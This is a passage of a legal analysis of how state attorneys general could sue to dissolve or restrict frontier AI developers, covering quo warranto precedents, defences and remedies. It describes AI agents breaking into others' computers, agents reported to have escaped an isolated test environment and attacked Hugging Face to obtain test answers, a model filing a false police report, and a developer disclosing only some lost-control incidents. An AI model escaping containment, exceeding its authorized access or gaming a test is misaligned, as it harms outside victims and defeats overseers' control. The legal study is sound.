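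- **No benefit to the organization.** She had not alleged that the NRA gained from the misconduct, that it existed mainly to carry it out, or that it could not continue its lawful work under new leaders.
- **Confusion of the NRA with its officers.** Some members had tried to reform the organization, and entrenched leaders had resisted them.
- **Better remedies.** James's other claims, for repayment and removal, dealt with the wrongdoing more precisely.
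- **Free speech.** Dissolving an advocacy group could affect the rights of its millions of members. Cohen did not treat this as an absolute bar, but he thought it called for caution.

State-imposed dissolution, he wrote, "should be the last option, not the first".

Part of this reasoning is open to challenge, because donors to a national organization are members of the public, and the NRA claimed about five million members, far more than the 873 people who gave statements about Northern Leasing. Cohen's point about who gained is more persuasive. Northern Leasing made money from its fraud, whereas the NRA lost money to its own executives, and dissolving it would have harmed it again.

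The rest of the case continued, and in June 2022 Cohen rejected the NRA's argument that the investigation was unconstitutional retaliation, as JURIST's *New York Supreme Court rejects NRA attempt to stop investigation* (2022) reported. LaPierre announced his resignation in January 2024, days before the trial. In February a jury found that the NRA had mismanaged its charitable assets, violated whistleblower protections and filed false reports. It held LaPierre liable for $5.4 million, of which he had already repaid about $1 million, and former treasurer Wilson Phillips liable for $2 million.

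Cohen decided the remaining remedies himself. In July 2024 he barred LaPierre from paid positions at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint the outside monitor that James wanted. The final judgment in December 2024 included reforms to the NRA's governance. The state removed the leader, recovered money and changed the organization's rules without dissolving it, though this took more than four years.

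### A hypothetical AI developer

Suppose a frontier developer is a Delaware public benefit corporation. It has promised in a published safety policy to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, but it has released two models without finishing the tests. Over eighteen months, its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, have entered other organizations' systems without permission six times. The intrusions exposed some confidential data and cost the victims money, but nobody was hurt. The company was four months late in answering the Delaware attorney general's subpoenas about the incidents. The attorney general now sues under section 284.

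A company may generally change its mind about a promise it made to the world at large, so breaking a voluntary policy is not unlawful in itself. It can become unlawful in at least two ways. First, the company may have deceived people. If it told customers that it tested every model while it was skipping the tests, it may have broken consumer protection law. New York's law covers conduct with a "capacity or tendency to deceive", even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. Second, a statute can require the company to follow its policy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

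The developer would point to the wording of its policy, since such documents often reserve considerable discretion. The California law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The developer would also make the weaker argument that California can enforce its own laws without Delaware's help. In a 2011 case about a coal company that had repeatedly broken federal mine safety rules, Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", and its reasoning did not limit this to Delaware's own statutes.

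The intrusions are a harder problem because the main federal computer crime law punishes intentionally entering a computer without authorization, and no employee of the developer intended these intrusions. The attorney general would cite *North River*, where the directors' failure to act counted as corporate conduct, and the case against Northern Leasing, which was liable because it profited from salespeople it did not supervise. After the second or third intrusion, the developer knew what its agents could do and kept selling them. The developer would reply that Northern Leasing paid commissions for the leases its salespeople obtained by fraud, whereas the developer earned nothing from the intrusions and had told its agents to stay out of other people's systems. The outcome would probably depend on internal records of what managers knew after each incident, and on what they changed.

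The late answers to the subpoenas are the easiest violation to prove and the least important. A judge can order a company that is late to produce the documents, and would probably regard a four-month delay as "formal or incidental" unless the company had used the time to destroy evidence.

On harm to the public, the developer is in a worse position than the NRA was, because the intrusions harmed outsiders and the company may have saved money by skipping its tests. It could still argue that six organizations with provable losses can sue for damages, and that Finch warned the state against involving itself in "the quarrels of private litigants". The attorney general would need to show that the same fault exposed many more people.

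The risk of a future catastrophe is therefore important to the case. The attorney general can rely on *North River*, under which conduct is enough if it "tends to produce" injury or may "menace the public welfare". Finch did not wait for the sugar trust to raise prices. California's legislature has also recognized this kind of risk. Its 2025 law defines a catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

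The developer could fairly reply that the sugar trust already controlled the refinery when the state sued. Finch was therefore judging the tendency of an existing arrangement, while a disaster caused by AI depends on a chain of later events, and experts disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is. Every frontier developer creates some of this risk, so the risk alone does not explain why the state should dissolve this one. A Delaware judge could also cite *Young*, where Marvel looked for an imminent threat and found none. He was ruling on an emergency order, not the final outcome, but his reluctance to judge the general welfare himself would apply at both stages.

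A court would probably accept risk as public harm if the attorney general tied it to specific unlawful acts. For example, the attorney general could show the danger with evidence that the company skipped testing whether its model could help with cyberattacks, and that its AI agents then broke into real systems. Testimony that advanced AI might someday cause a catastrophe would not be enough without evidence of such acts.

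**Seriousness and persistence.** Six intrusions among many millions of tasks is a very low rate, but the judge rejected the same kind of argument from Northern Leasing. That ruling is a limited precedent because the judge was applying a statute on repeated fraud, under which a small share of bad transactions is enough. Outside fraud, the attorney general would have to explain why six incidents amount to a "continuing abuse".

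The attorney general's best explanation would connect the three kinds of misconduct. The state would argue that the company promised to test its models, released them untested, saw its agents cause damage, and delayed when the state asked why. The developer would call the same events unrelated lapses by a fast-growing company and bring evidence that it fixed the cause of each intrusion. If the later intrusions happened the same way as the first, a judge would have trouble believing the developer.

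On these facts, the attorney general is most likely to lose on the question of whether milder remedies would suffice. No court has yet ordered the developer to do anything. A judge could require it to finish its tests, restrict its agents and accept outside inspections, and could punish it for contempt if it disobeyed. Cohen dismissed the NRA dissolution claims partly because narrower remedies were available, even though the alleged misconduct had gone on for years.

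The attorney general could object that this approach assumes the state will get a second chance. It works for late refunds and bad leases, where victims can get their money back, but a court cannot reverse a mass-casualty attack. Finch's opinion does not discuss lesser remedies, so *North River* does not require the state to try them first. This argument supports urgent action, but it does not show that dissolution is necessary, since an injunction can take effect much sooner. A judge would probably let the complaint go to trial and then refuse to dissolve the company. A second suit, after the developer had violated a court order, would look much more like *Northern Leasing* and would have a realistic chance of success.

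### Whether a public benefit purpose adds a ground

The attorney general could argue that a developer abuses the legal form Delaware gave it when it ignores the public purpose in its charter, such as developing AI for the benefit of humanity. *Decimo Club* offers some support, because the court revoked the club's charter when its real activities did not match the form it had chosen.

The comparison is limited because a nonprofit that exists to make profits for its members contradicts its legal form, while a public benefit corporation may make profits as long as its directors balance them against its purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A board that considered safety and released a model anyway may have balanced badly, but it would be hard to prove that it did not balance at all. Delaware also lets only stockholders sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must generally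 own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The developer would argue that an attorney general cannot avoid this limit by calling the same complaint an abuse of the charter.

Breach of purpose is therefore unlikely to succeed on its own, but it could strengthen the other grounds. If a company's charter commits it to safety, its managers cannot easily claim they did not know that the tests they skipped mattered to the public. A more specific commitment would help the attorney general more. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the directors of OpenAI Group would consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. Evidence that the directors had released an unsafe model to protect revenue would show that they broke this commitment, and they could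 not defend the decision as a reasonable balance between safety and returns.

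## Filing the case and meeting the defences

The clearest examples of how a quo warranto case starts come from Texas, where Attorney General Ken Paxton revived the action in 2024 after decades of little use. SpaceX is the only main developer with a Texas charter, and Texas sued OpenAI, a Delaware company, under consumer protection law rather than quo warranto. But prosecutors and developers in any state would face the questions raised in the Texas cases.

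### The demand for records

An attorney general usually wants a company's documents before accusing it of anything. Sections 12.151 and 12.152 of the Texas Business Organizations Code let the attorney general inspect any of a corporation's records on written request and require managers to permit the inspection "immediately". A company that refuses forfeits its right to do business in Texas, and its managers can face criminal charges.

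On February 7, 2024, three state officials took such a request to Annunciation House, a Catholic-inspired charity that shelters migrants in El Paso. Its lawyer offered to respond within 30 days, but the attorney general's office allowed only one day. The charity sued the next day, and a judge temporarily blocked the demand. Paxton then asked for permission to file a quo warranto suit to revoke the charity's charter. He first cited its failure to hand over the records, and later accused it of illegally harboring migrants.

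The word "immediately" raised a constitutional problem. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a business must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for records before it faces a penalty for refusing. Spirit AeroSystems, an aircraft parts maker, relied on *Patel* after Paxton demanded its records on manufacturing defects and diversity programs. *AG Ken Paxton's campaign against immigrant-serving groups gets boost from court rulings* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton's lawyers had told Annunciation House that "immediately" meant right away, but argued in Spirit's case that it meant within a reasonable time. A federal magistrate judge noticed the contradiction and held the statute unconstitutional.

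The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the statute in *Paxton v. Annunciation House* in May 2025 by reading "immediately" to mean that a company must act as soon as practicable, but that the company must have time to ask a court for a protective order. The federal appeals court accepted that reading in Spirit's case.

A developer would probably hand over test results and incident logs, but go to court to avoid handing over its model weights and its users' conversations. The statute covers "any record", which could arguably include weights. A judge worried about theft could let the state's experts examine the weights on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

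### Permission to file

The Texas attorney general must ask a trial judge for leave to file a quo warranto suit, and the statute requires "probable ground for the proceeding". The Supreme Court of Texas held that the judge should test only the written allegations, by assuming they are true and deciding whether they would support the action. The attorney general does not have to swear to them or attach any proof. The court wrote that granting leave "should be the norm".

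A judge can still refuse if the state describes conduct that no Texas law forbids, or if the legislature has expressly ruled out the action. In 1893 the court reversed an order granting leave against a group of insurers because the antitrust statute did not cover what they had allegedly done. A petition would probably pass this test if it accused a developer of knowingly letting its AI agents break into computers, but probably not if it called the developer's models too dangerous to exist without naming a law the company had broken.

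### Crimes as a ground

Annunciation House argued that crimes could not be a ground for quo warranto. The court rejected this argument, relying on article IV, section 22 of the Texas Constitution. That section directs the attorney general to stop corporations from exercising any power "not authorized by law" and, "whenever sufficient cause exists", to seek forfeiture of their charters. The court reasoned that no law authorizes a corporation to commit crimes. It found that supreme courts in other states, including Nebraska, Iowa and Ohio, had taken the same view since the late nineteenth century.

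The constitution also lets the legislature limit this power, but only "expressly". Unless it does so, the attorney general decides what counts as sufficient cause to sue, and a court decides whether the company should lose its charter.

Section 11.301 of the Business Organizations Code, the state's felony statute, is a much stricter route because it requires a conviction. Annunciation House argued that the legislature must have meant this to be the only way to close a company over crimes, because otherwise the state could use quo warranto to close a company that a jury had acquitted. The court replied that the two routes are separate, and that section 11.301 cannot expressly limit quo warranto because it never mentions it.

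That answer fits the constitution's wording, but it leaves the stricter statute with little practical use. An attorney general with no criminal conviction to rely on can use quo warranto to try to prove the crime in a civil case, where the state would normally have to show only that the crime more likely than not occurred.

The court decided that Paxton could file, but left open which crimes are serious enough, whether the state's religious freedom law protected the charity, and whether revocation would be the right remedy. It also settled that giving migrants food and shelter is not harboring under Texas law, so the state would have had to prove that Annunciation House knowingly helped people avoid detection. The charity said it had only provided shelter and asserted its constitutional right to keep officers out. A developer that insisted on a subpoena before opening its files could face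 a similar dispute over whether it was hiding misconduct or exercising its rights.

### From filing to appeal

Once a judge grants leave, the ordinary rules of civil litigation apply. The company can move to dismiss claims that have no basis in law or fact. If that fails, the two sides begin discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The judge can then decide the case without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute.

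The attorney general can also seek a temporary injunction that stops the company's operations before trial. Paxton asked for one against Annunciation House, but the trial judge refused, and the Supreme Court of Texas sent the request back without deciding it. The injunction hearing could be the most important one in a case against an AI developer, because an order to shut down its models for a year might do as much damage as losing its charter.

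Appeals in these cases usually go first to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, a new court that hears cases involving the state. *Annunciation House* went straight to the Supreme Court because the trial judge had ruled that state statutes were unconstitutional and blocked the attorney general on that basis. Even with a direct appeal, nearly sixteen months passed between the demand for records and the ruling that the state could start its case.

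### The groups Texas tried to close

Klibanoff counted at least a dozen organizations that Paxton had investigated with these powers, most of them nonprofits serving immigrants. Many faced demands for records or testimony but no suit to revoke their charters. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that one judge refused to let Paxton question the leader of a Catholic Charities shelter under oath. Paxton tried to revoke the charters of at least four groups and sued to ban another, the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), from Texas.

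| Group | Main activity | Quo warranto? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annunciation House | Shelter for migrants | Yes | State dismissed the case with prejudice, November 9, 2026 |
| FIEL Houston | Advocacy and services for immigrants | Yes | State dismissed the case with prejudice, November 9, 2026 |
| Jolt Initiative | Registering young Latino voters | Yes | State dismissed the case by November 20, 2026 |
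| Powered by People | Voter registration | Probably, since the stricter statute needs a felony conviction | Unclear |
| CAIR | Muslim civil rights | Unclear | State dismissed the case, November 16, 2026 |

Texas Attorney General Paxton sued FIEL in July 2024 for engaging in politics despite its nonprofit status. His office pointed out that the group had told supporters not to vote for Donald Trump. A trial judge denied leave to file, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed. FIEL's lawyers argued that Paxton had no authority over its federal tax status and was punishing it for its opinions.

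The Jolt case began with a television host's post in August 2024 about immigrants and voter registration tables outside Texas driver's license offices. Serrano (2026) describes the host's claims as unsubstantiated in *Lawsuit against Latino voting group Jolt Initiative dropped*. An undercover state investigator then posed as a father who wanted to register his absent daughter, and a Jolt volunteer explained how to do it. Texas law allows a parent to sign a child's application under some conditions, so the encounter may not have shown an offence.

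Paxton demanded Jolt's records, and Jolt sued him in federal court. According to Jolt Initiative's *Jolt v. Paxton Complaint* (2025), he withdrew the demand in return for Jolt dropping its case, then sought to revoke Jolt's charter on October 23, 2025, the same day the federal court closed the case. In *State's Motion for Leave to File Its Original Petition* (2025), the State of Texas accuses Jolt of criminal voter registration practices, but also complains about its "divisive rhetoric" and its criticism of Republicans. An attorney general who wants a judge to see the case as neutral law enforcement should leave out such material.

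The suits burdened the groups even though the state proved nothing in them. Powered by People spent more than $400,000 on its defence, according to Klibanoff, and Jolt said it had laid off staff and registered about 3,500 voters in a year when it would normally have registered 12,000. Team Brownsville, another aid group that Paxton had reportedly investigated, dissolved its Texas corporation in January 2026. Texas Signal's *A New Legal Terrain For Texas Nonprofits* reports that the group now operates under a New York organization, beyond the reach of a Texas charter suit.

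### One elected official

Paxton, a Republican, lost a race for the U.S. Senate on November 3, 2026, and is due to leave office in mid-January. His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, is a Democrat. Six days after the election, Paxton's office dropped its cases against Annunciation House (Ramirez 2026, *After nearly 3 years, AG Ken Paxton drops fight to shut down*) and FIEL. It dropped the CAIR and Jolt cases within the next two weeks. One of FIEL's lawyers complained in MALDEF's *TEXAS DROPS LAWSUIT SEEKING TO SHUT DOWN HOUSTON NONPROFIT* (2026) that the state had given no advance notice. Johnson plans to review all of Paxton's suits and has signaled that he will abandon some of the more controversial ones (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*).

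The same official could therefore start these cases without evidence, keep them going for years and end them without explanation. Defence costs would trouble a frontier developer less than they troubled Jolt, and the developer could benefit from how easily a case can end. The suit against the National Rifle Association took more than four years, which is longer than an attorney general's term in most states. A developer facing a similar suit could draw out the litigation and give money to the attorney general's opponent at the next election.

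Dismissal "with prejudice" creates another risk because it stops the state from bringing the same claims again, even under a new attorney general. A friendly attorney general could protect a developer by filing a weak suit against it and then dismissing the suit with prejudice. The state could still sue if the company broke the law again.

There is still a reasonable case for leaving the decision with one official. Voters can remove an attorney general, unlike a competitor or activist who files a private suit. A judge must also approve any revocation. The weakness in Texas is mainly in the first stage, where the judge does not look at evidence. The legislature could change this by expressly requiring sworn evidence before a judge grants leave. Ruben Garcia, the director of Annunciation House, has asked legislators to find a way to prevent a repeat. Until they do, the Supreme Court's ruling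 stands, and Johnson will have the same powers as Paxton.

### Speech and association

The best-known defence against a politically motivated suit comes from Alabama's attempt to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). In 1956, during the Montgomery bus boycott, the state's attorney general sued on the ground that the NAACP, a New York corporation, had not registered in Alabama as an out-of-state company. A judge banned the NAACP's activities before any hearing, ordered it to hand over its records, including its members' names, and fined it $100,000 when it withheld the names.

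In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the fine because forcing the NAACP to name the rest of its members would discourage people from joining. Members whose names had already become public had lost jobs and received threats. Alabama kept the ban in place and later made it permanent. It accused the NAACP of, among other things, supporting the boycott and helping Black students apply to the state university. In *NAACP v. Alabama ex rel. Flowers* (1964), the Court held that none of this justified expulsion. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the case was about people's freedom to associate to promote ideas, not a corporation's privilege of doing business. By then, the NAACP had been unable to operate in Alabama for eight years.

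A developer could use the 1958 decision to resist handing over users' names and conversations, especially those of journalists or political groups. It would be less able to withhold safety tests, which do not reveal anyone's beliefs. The 1964 decision would help if the state objected to what the company said, or to political opinions in its models' answers. But a developer is mainly a business, and the Constitution does not protect fraud or computer intrusion just because the company also publishes speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookstore where prostitution took place, because the closure law had nothing to do with selling books.

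A developer could also argue that the suit is retaliation. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Paxton's investigation of Media Matters, a press watchdog, because the investigation was probably retaliation for its reporting on the social network X. A developer that had publicly criticized an attorney general might get similar protection if it had good evidence that the criticism motivated the suit. Timing alone may not be enough, since the Supreme Court of Texas told judges to presume that the attorney general acts in good faith until a defendant presents evidence of bias. If rivals had done the same things, the developer could also claim selective enforcement, but it would have to show that the state spared similar companies and singled it out for an improper reason, such as its politics. An attorney general can reduce this risk by writing down the criteria for choosing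 a defendant before the investigation starts and applying them to every developer.

### Interstate commerce

Because a developer sells to customers in every state, it could argue that one state has no right to stop those sales. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against such commerce or burden it excessively.

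The interstate commerce argument has some force against a host state. The Supreme Court's 1910 ruling for a correspondence school still limits what a state can demand of an out-of-state company that sells there. But the argument is weaker than it used to be. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The Court was mainly concerned with discrimination against out-of-state businesses, and California applied the same rule to its own farmers.

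The argument is even weaker against the home state. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp.* (1987), the Court stressed that states create corporations and define their powers, even when the shareholders live elsewhere. Delaware would be withdrawing a charter that it granted. The developer's investors could charter a new company in another state, and Delaware's order would not forbid anyone from selling AI services across state lines.

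### Due process and excessive fines

Due process requires notice, a fair hearing and laws clear enough for people to know what they forbid. Annunciation House argued that letting an attorney general choose which crimes to pursue through quo warranto gave the office unlimited discretion. The Supreme Court of Texas disagreed because prosecutors always choose their cases and because the harboring law itself was clear.

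That reasoning would help an attorney general who relied on a specific criminal law. It would help much less if the complaint only accused a developer of "abuse" under Delaware's section 284, which does not define the word. The attorney general would reply that judges have given it a meaning over more than a century of decisions. A company that had kept breaking statutes after a formal warning would have trouble arguing that it lacked notice.

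The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, meaning those grossly out of proportion to the offence. The ban has applied to the states since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). The Supreme Court has extended it to some forfeitures of property but has not decided whether corporations can invoke it. Dissolution is also a poor fit for the word "fine", because a fine is paid to the government, while the money left after dissolution normally goes to the shareholders.

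The defence would be stronger if the state tried to keep the company's assets. Suppose six intrusions caused modest losses, and a court ordered the developer to surrender its model weights to the state without payment. The developer could compare the value of the weights, perhaps many billions of dollars, with the harm. The attorney general would answer that the order was meant to prevent future harm, not to punish. A court would be more likely to believe this if the state had no right to use or sell the weights.

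### Federal preemption

Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law when Congress says so, when Congress regulates a subject too fully to leave the states room, or when state and federal law conflict. Annunciation House argued that federal immigration law preempted Texas's harboring statute. The court assumed that a judge could refuse leave to file if the state's only ground was a preempted law. It rejected the argument because the Texas statute closely followed the federal one, under which Congress had already invited state officers to make arrests.

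In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Arizona law that let the state suspend or revoke the licences of employers who knowingly hired unauthorized workers. The law counted a corporate charter as a licence. Congress had barred most state penalties for hiring these workers but had exempted "licensing and similar laws", and the Court held that the exemption covered Arizona's law, including its power over charters. The case is useful to an attorney general because it shows that a federal ban on state penalties does not always protect a company's charter, although the result depended on the exemption.

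As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have passed a general law overriding state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal statute to override many of them. The White House sent Congress recommendations for that statute in March 2026. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own, so laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

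Even a broad federal statute would probably not preempt quo warranto or section 284, because both apply to every kind of corporation and are much older than AI. The House version of the 2025 moratorium exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and the White House's recommendations would also let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud.

The grounds for a suit are more vulnerable to federal preemption. If Congress overrode California's transparency law, an attorney general could no longer base a dissolution case on violations of it. A claim that the developer had lied to customers or broken into computers would probably survive. The developer might still argue that the state was using a corporate statute to regulate AI, particularly if the attorney general offered to drop the suit in return for new safety tests. This argument is serious because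 courts have sometimes treated lawsuits as a form of regulation. An attorney general should therefore base at least one ground on conduct that would be unlawful for any company, and be ready to prove the case on that ground alone.

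## Choosing between dissolution and a lesser court order

A judge hearing a dissolution case will want to know why a milder order would not be enough. In three suits from late 2026, Texas, a coalition of four nonprofit groups, and California each sought such an order, asking a court to change how developers build or sell AI models. None of them appears to have asked for dissolution, which neither a host state nor a private group can seek.

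### What the plaintiffs want

Two of the suits rely on an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on them left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

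Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23 under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. He alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe although it had encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and helped mass shooters. Paxton wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a broad injunction (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The injunction would require OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop it from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence, and get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

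An analysis by ChatGPT-6, published in *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), identifies a second claim, under a Texas law on children's online services called the SCOPE Act. Most of that law covers services where users have profiles and see each other's posts, which does not obviously describe a private conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI could also argue selective enforcement. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's Senate campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk. Paxton's successor will inherit the case in January unless Paxton drops it first.

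Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on November 12 under California's Unfair Competition Law. Besides the Hugging Face incident, they cite an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits ask the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

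The coalition has two legal problems. The first is that a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association in 2023. The harder problem is that no statute forbids developing artificial general intelligence, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists among five practices that the coalition calls unlawful. Another of the five is deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and hacking is already a crime. For the research, the coalition needs a judge to find that it is a public nuisance or simply "unfair". As of November 13, no defendant had filed a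 response and no court had ruled.

**California v. OpenAI.** Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had accepted safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of removing safeguards from models during experiments while assuring the public that the experiments were under strict control. Bonta says OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas.

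He is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. He wants orders to stop the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, restitution, and any profits from the violations. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The case is still at its opening stage.

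### The possible orders, from mild to severe

The table covers the orders in these suits and some that no one has yet sought against a frontier developer. The times are rough estimates that assume the defendant fights the case. A company that settles can accept most of these terms within weeks.

| Order | What the plaintiff must prove | Speed | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A violation of a law that carries one | Usually years | Makes violations more expensive but stops nothing |
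| Disgorgement (surrender of profits) | A violation, and profits that came from it | Usually years | Removes the reward for cutting corners |
| Court-appointed evaluator or monitor | Usually a violation that is likely to happen again | Months before trial, otherwise years | Exposes problems, and can prevent a release if the evaluator has a veto |
| Ban on a product or on training | Before trial, a probable violation and more harm from waiting than from the ban | Days to months | Stops the activity at that company while the order lasts |
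| Removal of directors | Serious misconduct by those directors | Usually years | Changes who makes decisions, but not the models |
| Forced sale | Usually an antitrust violation that narrower orders would not cure | Years | Puts the same models under new owners |
| Bar from the state | In New York, conduct that would justify dissolving a local company | Years | Moves the activity elsewhere |
| Dissolution | Grave and continuing abuse that harms the public and, in practice, the failure of milder remedies | Years | Ends the company, but not necessarily its models |

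A more severe order does not always do more for safety. A two-month ban on training might prevent more harm than a forced sale, although it is much less drastic for the shareholders.

### Penalties and profits

Civil penalties are the easiest remedy to justify because the state often does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that Texas claims it can punish a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it. On that view, an attorney general could sue over any difference between a developer's published safety promises and its internal practice.

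The size of the penalty depends mostly on how a court counts violations. If a California judge counted only the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the maximum for the two defendants together would be about $400,000, which is trivial for a company that Texas says is worth more than $1.4 trillion. If the judge counted each time a Californian read a misleading safety statement, the maximum for a million readings would be $2.5 billion per defendant. California courts have accepted this kind of counting. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

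Newer laws written for AI set their own limits:

- **California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue.
- **New York's RAISE Act** will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature originally passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, but lowered them in a deal with the governor.
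- **The EU AI Act** allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2, 2026. For practices that the Act bans outright, the limit is 7% or €35 million.

The European limit is the only one of the three that rises with a company's revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, while the maximum penalty for a single violation in California is $1 million. A developer that expects to earn billions by releasing a model a few months early might reasonably decide to risk the California penalty. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the recent hacking incidents, but Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree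 about whether the AI Act covers them. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models.

Disgorgement scales with the gain, so in principle it deters better than a fixed penalty. California has let its attorney general seek it in unfair competition cases since 2024. But it is hard to say how much OpenAI gained from poorly monitored testing. A judge might use the money the company saved by not building a more secure test environment, or some share of its revenue from the models it tested. The two figures could differ by a factor of a thousand, and a developer that spends more than it earns would argue that it has no profits.

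Money is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. No developer could pay for such harm, so a state worried about it needs an order that takes effect before it happens.

### Evaluators and bans

A monitor watches a company and reports to the judge. The evaluator that Texas wants would have more power, because OpenAI could not release a new model without the evaluator's approval. Requiring approval would help against dangers that begin when customers get access, such as a chatbot that gives harmful advice to teenagers. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. An order meant to prevent a similar incident would have to cover the research itself.

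Florida has asked for an order of that kind. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, on ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The parties had already spent part of the summer disputing which court should hear the case, which a federal judge returned to the Florida courts (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The state's request was still pending in mid-November.

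Bot Mutiny relates that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. No court had ordered the pause, and the timing does not prove that Florida caused it, since California was investigating OpenAI in the same month. OpenAI can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, which is the main reason to want a court order even when a developer is cooperating.

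A judge can act much faster than the Florida court has. In an emergency, a temporary restraining order can take effect within days, and a preliminary injunction can then last until trial. California judges normally weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm to each side. But if a statute authorizes the injunction and a public agency will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The nonprofits would not get this presumption. A developer could overcome the presumption by showing that a ban would do it grave or irreparable damage, as a long ban on training probably would. The judge would then compare the actual harms, and Bonta's evidence of repeated incidents would matter a great deal.

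Final orders under nuisance law can take far longer. California cities and counties sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in older homes and settled in 2019 for $305 million. Lead paint harms children slowly, so the delay was bad but did not defeat the purpose of the suit. But AI developers release several new models a year, so the models in the original complaint would be long out of use by the time a similar case ended.

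### Changing who runs or owns the company

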